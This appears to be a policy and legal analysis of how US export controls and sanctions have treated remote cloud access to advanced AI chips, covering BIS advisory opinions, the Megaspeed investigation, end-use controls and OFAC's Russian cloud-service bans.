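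The export takes place only when someone gives a person abroad, or a foreign person in the United States, the means to read the material, such as a password, a decryption key or even the location of a file. Benesch's *Export Controls Evolving for InfoSec Threats to Cloud, SaaS, IaaS, AI Platforms* explains that under the companion provision, § 734.19, anyone who passes on such access information knowing that it will lead to a release of the technology needs the same authorization as for the release itself.

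BIS thus began to consider who could read technical data as well as where it was, but it made no such change for computers. The difference is defensible, because anyone who can read a chip design has obtained it, whereas a chip can be used remotely without being handed over. The carve-out also helps little with computing as opposed to storage, because a cloud normally has to decrypt data before processing it, and the data is then no longer protected end to end.

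### How well the reasoning holds up

The strongest point in BIS's favor is that the customer receives nothing on the control list. An earlier decision supports this point. According to Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access*, BIS decided in 2004 that merely operating a controlled item is not a deemed export. It rejected the theory that a person who operates a controlled machine learns how to use it and so receives "use" technology. The foreign national would have to receive information covering all six activities in the EAR's definition of use: operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. A cloud customer learns little about overhauling a server. The decision also undercuts the Cox Committee's view that foreigners who logged in to American supercomputers were generally receiving deemed exports.

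The 2009 opinion depends on what the company told BIS, and BIS warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. An AI developer that rents 1,000 H100s for several months differs from the customers in the letter because it may reserve particular machines, and the provider will probably know who it is and roughly what it is doing. The provider could not easily claim that it was impossible to tell who was using which system, and it would be more likely to have the knowledge that triggers the US-person controls. BIS's central answer, that computing services are not exports, would probably not change, because the provider would still not ship anything to the customer.

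BIS wrote the opinion more than 13 years before it controlled AI chips. The access limits in License Exception APP did not cover Chinese nationals, so BIS gave up little control over China by interpreting them loosely. After October 2022, the same position left Chinese companies a route to computing power that BIS was trying to deny them. That is a reason to reconsider the policy, but it does not show that BIS misread its regulations, because its reasoning does not depend on how powerful the computer is.

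Few people seem to have foreseen this. Villasenor warned in 2011 that a hands-off approach to the cloud would amount to a "de facto weakening" of export controls, but he was worried about controlled information leaking through the cloud and did not discuss foreign companies renting computing power. Burns and Schoorl likewise criticized BIS mainly for leaving customers unsure what they could safely upload.

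An advisory opinion has limited legal force. It interprets the EAR without changing them, as Gatti and Rothberg noted, and applies only to the facts it discusses. It does not bind other agencies, and a court could read the regulations differently. Still, companies had good reason to rely on these three opinions. BIS kept all three on its *Advisory Opinions* page, and none of the later entries, which run to September 2023, addresses cloud computing. In January 2026, Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) still said that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports.

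### Does ECRA already cover remote access?

BIS wrote the 2009 opinion without a permanent statute behind it. The Export Administration Act had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had kept the EAR in force under emergency powers. Congress replaced this arrangement with ECRA in 2018. ECRA covers certain activities of US persons as well as the movement of items, so it reaches some services, but it does not mention remote access.

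Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether that omission leaves BIS without authority over remote access. The law firm Freshfields writes that the Remote Access Security Act would "introduce" the authority to limit remote access, which implies that BIS lacks it today. Senator McCormick has said so outright. Others describe the bill as a clarification. The think tank IAPS, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, says that BIS "does not interpret its authorities" to include cloud services, which places the gap in BIS's reading of the law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says that the bill aims to clarify the scope of existing authority. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said that the bill "makes it clear" that export control law covers cloud computing. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access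 Security Act* says that the bill would "expressly expand" BIS's authority, which fits either view. People often choose such verbs loosely, so the wording of the statute is better evidence.

Burns makes the fullest case that BIS needs new authority from Congress to require licenses for remote access. He argues that ECRA limits BIS to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of commodities, software and technology. Earlier statutes used the same terms, and BIS relied on them in its 2009 opinion. He concludes that licensing remote access would depart from a longstanding policy rather than close a loophole. One could add that Congress kept the old terms when it passed ECRA nine years after the opinion, which suggests that it was content with how BIS read them. That inference is not very strong, because Congress may never have considered a letter signed by the director of one BIS division.

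Burns's account of 2009 also has a problem. The provisions BIS cited in its letter were all in the EAR, which BIS can amend, not in a statute, and ECRA did not yet exist. BIS amended the EAR in 2016 when it decided that storing encrypted data abroad was not an export, and the EAR's definition of an export already has a special rule for satellites. Someone who thinks BIS could have acted alone would say it could have amended its definitions for AI chips too.

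The definition of an in-country transfer looks easiest to extend. If a Malaysian operator rents its chips to a company in Beijing, BIS could say that the Beijing company is the new end user and that the operator needs a license. But the EAR, as Schoorl quotes them, define an end user as a person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, and a cloud customer uses the chips without receiving them. Even if BIS deleted the word "receives", it would still have to explain how a transfer to a customer in Beijing takes place within Malaysia.

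The argument is weaker still for chips in the United States, because they never leave the country and the deemed export rule does not cover remote use. BIS would have to treat the remote use of a machine in Virginia as a shipment of that machine to China. The 2016 amendment is a weak precedent for this, because it narrowed the meaning of "export", and an agency needs less authority to reduce its control than to expand it.

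Courts would also have been less deferential to a new reading. Moloney (2025) writes that courts are now redefining how much authority Congress has delegated to agencies, a particular concern for agencies that rely on broad statutory terms, including BIS. A cloud company challenging a license requirement for remote access could have quoted BIS's letters of 2009, 2011 and 2014 against it.

BIS therefore could have withdrawn its opinions without Congress, but doing so would not have given it the power to require licenses for computing time. It had much stronger legal authority to control the chips themselves, as it did in November 2026.

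## 2022 to 2026: Chinese companies rent the chips they cannot buy

After October 2022, Chinese companies could no longer buy the best American chips, but they could still pay someone abroad to run their programs on those chips. There is good evidence that many did, but much less evidence of how much computing they rented.

### What the chip rules covered

The October 2022 rule required licenses to send China advanced AI chips and computers that contain them, and restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers. It also covered the equipment that makes chips. At first, a chip fell under 3A090 only if it was both very powerful and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips and sold these versions in China as the A800 and H800. For a year, Chinese developers could therefore buy chips nearly as good as the restricted ones, and had less reason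 to rent.

In October 2023 BIS replaced this test with simpler thresholds that also covered those chips. It would apply a presumption of denial to license applications for China and the rest of Country Group D:5, and a presumption of approval to applications for the other countries newly under the requirement, unless the headquarters test applied to the buyer.

The 2023 rule did not restrict renting chips. BIS instead asked for public comment on cloud access. The terms it used for chip sales do not describe renters well. One note lists purchaser, consignee and end user as examples of the roles a Chinese company can have in a transaction. A company that buys only computing time is not a purchaser or consignee of the chip, and does not easily count as an end user.

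### Who rented, and where

Some of the clearest evidence of Chinese use of American clouds comes from China's public institutions, which publish their purchasing documents. Reuters reviewed more than 50 of these in August 2024 and found at least 11 institutions seeking restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services as the provider but went through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University paid 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for an account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. That is enough money for a research project but far too little to train a leading model. Private AI companies have more to spend but do not have to publish such documents.

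In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported an arrangement almost identical to the Malaysian rental, but with more than twice as many chips. It traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to a data center in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought them from Aivres, an American server maker part-owned by the Chinese company Inspur. The customer for the computing was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai.

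People in the Chinese industry describe such arrangements as common. In 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article from the business magazine Caijing about the growing risks of computing in Southeast Asia, several people who work with data centers said that many Chinese AI companies train their models abroad and run the finished models at home. They move training because it needs more computing power. Another person in the industry had spent the past year or two helping Chinese companies look over data centers in Southeast Asia.

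The most prominent accusation concerns Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote on X that Moonshot had trained its AI on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get around US export controls. He also accused it of copying the abilities of Anthropic's best model by training on that model's output. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and came close to the best American models in several evaluations. Caijing's account of the post does not give the number of chips or name the cluster's owner. Kratsios may have seen intelligence, but his claim is much harder to check than the purchasing documents.

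In August, BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese companies get computing power through third parties abroad, apparently in response to Kratsios's post. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the review as mapping legal rentals. Caijing says earlier reviews had looked only at smuggling.

Caijing agrees that renting is usually lawful but lists three exceptions. A company breaks the law if it is on the Entity List or a Treasury sanctions list and rents controlled chips without permission, if it hides the real customer behind a shell company or false documents, or if it smuggles the chips into China. The claim about the Entity List is doubtful because that list, unlike Treasury's sanctions, restricts items, not services.

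### How much computing

These cases do not show how much computing power Chinese companies rent in total, but Caijing reports two signs of the region's rapid growth. The research firm Structure Research found that contracted data center capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. Nvidia's filings show that the share of its revenue billed to Singapore rose over a similar period from 15 percent, or about $2.7 billion, to around 22 percent.

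Neither figure measures how much Chinese companies rent. Contracted capacity can include unfinished buildings, servers with no AI chips, and customers from any country. Nvidia's figure is based on billing location, and according to Caijing, more than 99 percent of the equipment billed to Singapore ends up elsewhere. An estimate would require knowing how many chips each operator rents to companies with Chinese parents, and for how many hours. Operators have that information but rarely publish it.

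### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud operator in Singapore, was at the center of the argument in 2026. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the company sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. Such sales were generally lawful, but US officials also suspect Megaspeed of sending chips to China, which would have been illegal.

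Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, and took its present name in March 2023. Accounts that Reuters examined in *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (AsiaOne, 2026) show that its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from zero to more than $200 million. Yet it spent less than $1 million in cash on investments in 2024, which suggests that it got most of its hardware on credit or that someone else paid.

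Megaspeed quickly bought $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation. Most came through the American subsidiary of Inspur, which is under US sanctions for aiding the Chinese military. The chips went to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia.

Investigators had to answer two questions, one of which was whether the chips had stayed there. Tom's Hardware reported that US officials had noticed a mismatch between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the capacity of its disclosed data centers. That could mean that the chips went to China, or that they were in storage or in data centers Megaspeed had not disclosed.

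The other question was who controlled Megaspeed. If it had a Chinese parent, the headquarters test would have required a license for sales to it after November 17, 2023, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Its registered owner is Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023, and the only officers listed for either company are two Singapore citizens. According to media reports, Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, stepped down as managing director in late 2023. But Singapore's government says she was still chief executive and one of the company's "key controllers" when it investigated her. Corporate filings evidently did not show who was running Megaspeed, though that does not prove it had a Chinese parent.

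An Nvidia spokesman defended Megaspeed in The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, saying that it belonged entirely to a company based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. He said Nvidia staff had visited its sites several times, found no evidence of diversion, and seen "a small commercial cloud". But $2 billion worth of chips is a lot for a small cloud business. Site visits may also not catch diversion, because smugglers in other cases have removed chips from servers after an inspection. Megaspeed says that it has complied with US law.

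### Three governments investigate

The Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments gave these dates in a joint statement on November 16, 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

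According to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore started its own investigation in February 2025 and did not know that the United States was interested in Megaspeed until BIS inspected the company on June 24. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police were looking for false declarations under Singaporean law. Companies under investigation had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere.

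The police could not find that out from records in Singapore alone. They sought information about Supermicro, the American server supplier, which they say cooperated only to a limited extent. They first asked US authorities for help in July 2025 and repeated the request several times, but say they have received little. In February 2026 they concluded that there was not enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

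Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centers and brings in its own servers. Tan (2026) reported in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* that Malaysia does not require a permit to import AI chips. It has required one to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country only since July 2025, so earlier shipments would not have needed it. The trade ministry is reviewing whether chips left the country improperly, and says it did not clear either company when it visited the data centers.

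Investigators elsewhere have stronger evidence of smuggling. By July 2026 Singapore had charged four people and four companies, some of them with fraud over server purchases. The first three people appeared in court in early 2025, after an anonymous tip, according to Fortune (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. Such smuggling was already illegal, so a rule on renting would not change the law that applies to it. But a cloud business can give smugglers a plausible reason to order thousands of chips.

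### November 2026

The case became a political crisis after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang. Some US officials suspected her of working with Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia's board brought him back less than two weeks later, after President Trump intervened. Megaspeed, which says Alice Huang left in August 2025, announced an investigation of its export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

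Members of Congress asked why Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List two years into an investigation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay. Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he had been trying not to upset China. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have given the department 30 days to decide, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) recounts.

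On November 23, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. They now need a license for anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Prosecutors had not announced any charges against Megaspeed. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, which says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips. As a Chinese company's subsidiary, Apex would already have needed a license for advanced chips, so the listing mainly extends that requirement to everything else subject to the EAR.

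Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing would work because BIS had left out a footnote that it often uses to extend such bans to goods made abroad with US technology. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips. BIS replied that its existing rules cover AI chips made abroad and that exporting any to Megaspeed is now illegal. Even if BIS is right, the listing restricts only what Megaspeed can receive and does not by itself stop the company from renting out the chips it already has. A rule that BIS issued a week earlier addresses renting more directly by requiring licenses for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies.

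### Is renting better than selling?

Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the House bill on remote access, told Congress that the cloud gives China "a real tool to sidestep" export restrictions. People who take this view argue that a model trained on rented chips is just as capable as one trained on chips the developer owns. This matters only if Chinese companies can rent enough linked chips for long enough to train a leading model, and cannot get as much computing power at home. A ban on renting would achieve little if Chinese chips were just as good and as plentiful.

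Lennart Heim and Janet Egan, who wrote about cloud access to controlled chips in 2023, thought renting out chips preserved some US leverage that selling them gave up. The United States can do little about how a Chinese company uses a chip it has bought, but a cloud operator can watch what a customer does and cut it off. To use that leverage, the operator has to know who the customer is and act before the customer downloads the finished model. It must also either want to act or answer to a government that can make it.

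Later evidence supports Lawler's side on the first point. Chinese companies moved training abroad, which would make little sense if they could do it as well at home. Kimi K3 may show that rented chips can produce a model close to the best, but only if Kratsios was right about Thailand. Even if he was, nobody has shown how much of the training took place there.

Chinese companies' behavior in November 2026 also supports Heim and Egan. As the scandal grew, the companies tried to reserve computing capacity abroad before Washington could restrict it, according to three unnamed people whom Reuters quoted in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) adds that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in capacity. The companies would not have had to hurry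 if they had owned chips in Beijing. Nvidia also had some leverage. Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reports that it set a 51 percent non-Chinese quota for partners that rent out its chips overseas.

But nobody in Washington used that leverage for most of this period. In August 2026, nearly four years after the first chip rule, BIS was still working out who rented what. It did not require overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users until November. Megaspeed is a particularly poor example of supervised access, because two years of investigation had not publicly established where all its chips were. Heim and Egan's argument is stronger for an American cloud company, which US authorities can directly investigate and order to act, than for an operator in Johor that rents space in someone else's building.

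The answer also depends on what Chinese companies would do if they could not rent. Heim and Egan compared renting with selling, but the United States was not allowing sales of its most advanced chips to China. Companies that could not rent those chips would have to use weaker hardware, do less computing, or buy smuggled chips. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million, so some buyers were evidently willing to buy smuggled chips. The comparison with selling fits the H200 better, since BIS now considers sales of it to China case by case. Anyone who would approve such a sale has little reason to object to renting out the same chip in Malaysia, where the operator can still turn it off.

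## 2022 to 2025: Controls on end uses and on Americans reach some remote computing

Before November 2026 a company could usually rent chips to a Chinese customer without a license. But Part 744 of the EAR, which contains BIS's end-use and end-user controls, restricted such rentals in two ways. Americans needed a license to help with certain weapons and intelligence work, even if they supplied only a service. Anyone, American or not, needed a license to supply an item subject to the EAR for that work. In May 2025 BIS explained how both controls applied to training AI models.

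### What Americans may not support

The US-person control is § 744.6 of the EAR. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which BIS has since moved to another part of the EAR, US persons include citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law, and anyone who is in the United States. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, which gives the text as of August 2026, lists what they may not "support" without a license:

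- nuclear explosive devices, except in certain exempted countries
- missiles in or by a country of missile concern
- chemical or biological weapons anywhere
- whole plants for making the ingredients of chemical weapons, outside a group of partner countries
- military-intelligence end uses and end users in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few embargoed or terrorism-listed countries, such as Iran and North Korea

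The last entry matters most to a cloud company with Chinese customers. BIS added it in January 2021 because ECRA had directed the president to control what US persons do in connection with foreign military intelligence services. BIS defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services or national guard. It defines a military-intelligence end use as work on military items, such as developing, operating or repairing them, that is meant to support such an organization.

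Section 744.6 defines "support" in four ways. Three cover goods that are not subject to the EAR: shipping them from one foreign country to another, transferring them within a country, and facilitating either. The fourth is performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" a listed end use or end user. Selling computing time is a service, as BIS accepted in its 2009 opinion, so a US cloud company can need a license even if no controlled item moves.

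The wording has become stricter since that 2009 opinion, when a service counted only if the provider knew it would "directly assist" the forbidden work. Now the provider need only know that the service may assist or benefit that work. BIS presumes denial of license applications for support to military intelligence, and it denies applications for support to weapons work if the support would make a material contribution.

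The list still leaves out most of a foreign government's security forces. An American company is not supporting a military-intelligence end user if it runs logistics software for an ordinary Chinese army unit or serves a civilian spy agency. Congress later gave BIS authority over Americans' dealings with "specific foreign military, security, or intelligence services". BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed using this authority to cover military end users, military production and intelligence agencies generally. Two years later, the proposal was still not in the text of § 744.6, although BIS could have filled this gap without new legislation.

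BIS can also notify Americans that a particular activity needs a license because it "could involve" support for a listed end use. Since October 2022, it has used this power to restrict American support for advanced chip plants in China. An American who services certain foreign-made equipment at such a plant needs a license even without knowing of any link to weapons, because BIS has already decided there could be one. The eCFR contains no similar notice for AI training. Such a notice would have meant that BIS didn't have to prove what an American cloud company knew about the use of a customer's model, though it would not have bound foreign operators.

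### Controls on what an item is for

The other kind of control applies to items, so people who are not American must also follow it. Several sections of Part 744 require a license to export, reexport or transfer items subject to the EAR when the sender knows that the items are for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons or for military intelligence. BIS calls these "catch-all" controls because they can cover items that would otherwise need no license.

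BIS wrote § 744.23 specifically for computing and chipmaking. Its supercomputer provision, introduced in October 2022, covers a range of chips, computers and components, many of them less powerful than an H100. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a license if the sender knows that the item is for building, running or repairing a supercomputer "located in or destined to" Macau or a D:5 country. The location of the machine's users doesn't matter, so a part for a supercomputer in Malaysia does not need a license under this provision even if all the users are in Shanghai.

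Another provision of § 744.23 contains the headquarters test for advanced computing items. As an example of a company the test covers, the regulation gives a cloud or data server provider headquartered in China but located elsewhere. BIS evidently had cloud providers in mind, but its example is a Chinese operator, not a foreign operator with Chinese customers. From January 2025 this provision applied only to less powerful chips and certain memory chips, because BIS had moved the test for the most powerful chips to § 742.6, as Wise explains.

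Neither provision therefore covered the ordinary Malaysian rental. Part 744 could require a license for it only because of what the customer intended to do with the model.

### The policy statement of May 13, 2025

BIS addressed that possibility the same month it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) said that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in D:5 countries or Macau. It listed three situations in which someone "may" need a license.

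| Situation | Who may need a license | What that person must know about the training |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sends chips to a company such as a foreign cloud operator | The exporter, reexporter or transferor | The operator will use the chips to train AI models for a party headquartered in D:5 or Macau |
| Chips that a cloud operator already has get a new end user or end use in the same country | The party making the transfer | The recipient will use the chips to train models for such a party |
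| An American provides support or performs a contract, service or job | The American | The work will be used for such training or may assist it |

In every situation, the person must also have knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This condition appears in the sentence before the list, and a reader who misses it could think BIS required licenses for all AI training on behalf of Chinese companies.

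The statement covers training "for or on behalf of" Chinese parties. *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability-Based Enforcement*, by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, interprets that phrase as "directly or indirectly". On that reading, a Chinese developer could not avoid the controls by having a Singaporean middleman sign the contract. BIS did not mention running a finished model. A US cloud company would still need a license to run one for a military-intelligence body, because § 744.6 covers any service that may benefit such a body.

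The statement created no new license requirement, since BIS was interpreting controls already in force. But exporters could no longer convincingly claim that they had never considered the military use of a trained model. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the documents BIS released that month are not regulations, but says that together they set new standards for what companies can be taken to know.

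BIS also threatened to add foreign companies to the Entity List if they trained models that could support these end uses for Chinese parties, even if the companies broke no rule. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compares this threat to a "secondary sanction", a penalty on foreigners for dealings that US law does not directly cover.

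### Warning signs for sellers

On the same day, BIS published a longer document for companies that sell or ship chips. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 red flags, meaning facts that should make a seller suspicious. Most concern smuggling:

- The customer bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or has bought far more since then.
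- It gives only a home address for a quantity of chips that no individual would need, or its address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company.
- It shares an address, or nearly does, with a party on a US restricted list.
- It has almost no presence online, or the English version of its website differs suspiciously from the others.
- The seller cannot find out where the chips will go or where the customer's parent has its headquarters.
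- The company receiving the chips is in a business, such as freight forwarding, that has no use for so many.
- The purchaser is in a country that requires a license for these chips.
- The data center cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space to run them.

The last red flag is a cloud operator that "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China. This went further than the law at the time, which generally allowed operators to serve ordinary Chinese companies. BIS also suggested that sellers ask cloud operators to attest that they do not provide chips for training models on behalf of parties headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The attestation makes no exception for models unrelated to weapons or intelligence, so an operator that provided chips for training models only to Chinese retailers could not truthfully sign it, even though it needed no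 license to serve them.

BIS also recommended that sellers check when a new customer was incorporated and who owns it, obtain a certificate of end use, and visit the data center or hire an auditor. It advised extra scrutiny of data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. A Malaysian data center built just for the Beijing company's 1,000 chips would fall well below that threshold. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips would need about 0.7 megawatts, and perhaps twice that with cooling and the rest of the servers.

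Some of the signs fit Megaspeed, which grew enormously after October 2022 and seemed to import more chips than its disclosed data centers could hold. But many honest cloud companies also started buying AI chips only after that date, when demand rose sharply. The apparent mismatch is stronger evidence, because a company has little reason to buy chips it cannot use.

### A chatbot for a retailer

An American cloud company does not need a BIS license to train a customer-service chatbot for a Chinese retailer on H100s in Virginia. The chips do not move, so the company is not exporting, reexporting or transferring them. It is a US person performing a service, but a customer-service chatbot is not a listed end use and a retailer is not a listed end user. The policy statement does not change this, because although the company knows it is training a model for a Chinese party, it has no knowledge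 that anyone will use the model for weapons or military intelligence.

Halfway through the work, the company learns that its customer is developing the model for an intelligence unit of the Chinese army, and that the retail chatbot was a cover story. Because the company now knows that its service may benefit a military-intelligence end user in China, it needs a license under § 744.6 to continue. BIS reviews such license applications with a presumption of denial, so in practice the company has to stop. It should also keep the customer from downloading the partly trained model, because providing the download would be another service. The company did not break this rule by doing the earlier work, unless it had ignored signs of the customer's real purpose.

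The answer is less certain if the customer really is a retailer but also has an unrelated contract with the intelligence unit. Training the retailer's shopping chatbot does not obviously help the unit, but "may assist or benefit" is broad, so a careful company would ask BIS before going ahead.

### A Malaysian operator with the same customer

Now suppose that the cloud operator is Malaysian, keeps its chips near Kuala Lumpur, and learns that it is training the model for the army's intelligence unit. Section 744.6 does not apply to the operator, because it is not a US person, but it does apply to any American engineer on the operator's staff who knows about the project, because "support" includes employment. The eCFR exempts many Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain partner countries, but only from the restrictions on chip plants.

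The operator's own obligations depend on the chips, which are subject to the EAR even in Malaysia. The supplier would have needed a license if it had known about the project before shipping them. But the operator learned the truth after the chips arrived, so BIS would have to rely on the second situation in its policy statement, an in-country transfer.

The operator could argue that it has transferred nothing, because it still owns and runs the chips and still uses them to sell computing time. The statement supports this argument somewhat by referring to use "by the transferee", which suggests that someone else must receive the chips. But BIS defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user, and training a model for an intelligence unit is a different use from training one for a retailer. If a change in end use alone counts as a transfer, the operator needs a license to continue.

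BIS's argument is probably stronger, because its definition treats a change of use as sufficient by itself. It would still have a much weaker case against the operator than against the American company, whose service § 744.6 covers directly. But the operator would be unwise to rely on that uncertainty, because BIS could cut off its supply of new chips by adding it to the Entity List, which doesn't require proving a violation.

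### What the controls missed

All of these conclusions depend on what the provider knows, and a Chinese intelligence unit has a strong incentive to conceal its role. The EAR defines knowledge broadly enough to cover a provider that ignores warning signs, but a provider that cannot see what its customers run may not notice any. Under the 2009 opinion, it also did not have to ask customers their nationality.

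BIS did not withdraw that advice in 2025, but it encouraged chip sellers to ask cloud operators about their users. Operators were still free not to question their users, but one that couldn't answer a seller's questions could lose its supply of chips. This probably discouraged Chinese rentals more than the license requirement did, though it depended on sellers turning away large orders over business that was usually legal.

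Even a provider that can see everything a customer runs may not be able to tell what a model is for. The same language model can answer shoppers' questions and summarize intercepted messages, and its developer may sell it to the army a year after training. If nobody knew of such a plan during training, the provider did not need a license. A test based on purpose works better for a specialized product, such as a missile guidance program, than for the general-purpose models that worried BIS.

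Most of the known Chinese rentals were commercial or academic, and there is no public evidence that the providers knew of a forbidden use. The law firm Wiley says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that export controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access before the November 2026 rule. This is true for ordinary customers but too broad as a general claim, given § 744.6. BIS called § 744.24, the control on data centers it added that month, a "logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the earlier controls did not cover as much.

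Neither the policy statement nor the companion guidance cites a case in which BIS penalized anyone for training a model for a forbidden end user. BIS wrote both documents as warnings, so the omission does not prove there were none. BIS based its November 2026 action against Megaspeed on the risk that chips would be diverted, not on what customers had trained, so it was not such a case.

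## 2022 to 2025: Sanctions on Russia ban cloud services directly

From September 12, 2024, OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, made it illegal for an American cloud company to host supply-chain software for a retailer in Moscow, even if the software stayed on a server in Virginia and the retailer had no connection to weapons. The ban applied to the service itself and did not rely on BIS's definition of an export. In 2025 the same company could still train a chatbot for a retailer in Shanghai without a license from BIS.

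### The emergency powers behind the bans

OFAC's authority comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Under the act, a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat can prohibit many kinds of transactions in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. On April 6, 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Biden used the act to issue Executive Order 14071.

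The order bans the supply of services to anyone located in Russia, but only in categories that the Treasury secretary chooses in consultation with the secretary of state. The ban applies to services supplied "from the United States, or by a United States person, wherever located", according to OFAC's summary in a Federal Register notice. In practice, OFAC's director chooses the categories and can add one by issuing a "determination" of a page or two.

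The order covers the "exportation" of services as well as their "sale, or supply", so a company can't defend itself by showing that no chip or program crossed a border. It also bars Americans from approving or facilitating a foreigner's transaction that an American could not legally carry out. An American executive at a Malaysian cloud company could break the order by approving a sale to Russia that Malaysian colleagues were free to make.

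The EAR also rested on IEEPA when BIS wrote its 2009 opinion, so the president could have restricted computing services even then. ECRA does not mention remote access, so BIS cannot simply copy OFAC today, but the president can still use IEEPA. Senator McCormick may be right that BIS has no authority over remote access, but his complaint does not apply to the government as a whole.

### Quantum computing, 2022

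OFAC first applied the order to computing on September 15, 2022. Its *Prohibitions Related to Certain Quantum Computing Services* (2022) banned the supply of quantum computing services to anyone in Russia starting October 15. Sanction Law (2025) explains that BIS was imposing its own controls on quantum hardware, software and technology for Russia, and the law firm Steptoe says OFAC acted to "buttress" those controls.

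Few organizations own a quantum computer, and most people who use one do so over the internet, so export controls on the machines alone would have left that access open. OFAC said it would define the banned services to include infrastructure, web hosting and data processing related to quantum computing, as well as custom programming and the management of computer facilities. BIS had placed much the same kinds of services outside the EAR in 2009.

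The determination has two exclusions. Americans may still serve a company in Russia that a US person owns or controls. They may also provide services connected with closing or selling a business in Russia that no Russian owns or controls. A German manufacturer could therefore keep an American supplier while leaving Russia.

A second measure applied to the customers. According to Sanction Law, it allowed the government to sanction anyone it determined to have operated in Russia's quantum computing sector, including by freezing their assets. The commercial stakes were low, because quantum computers could do little useful work in 2022. The episode matters more as a legal model, in which BIS controlled the machines and OFAC controlled remote use of them.

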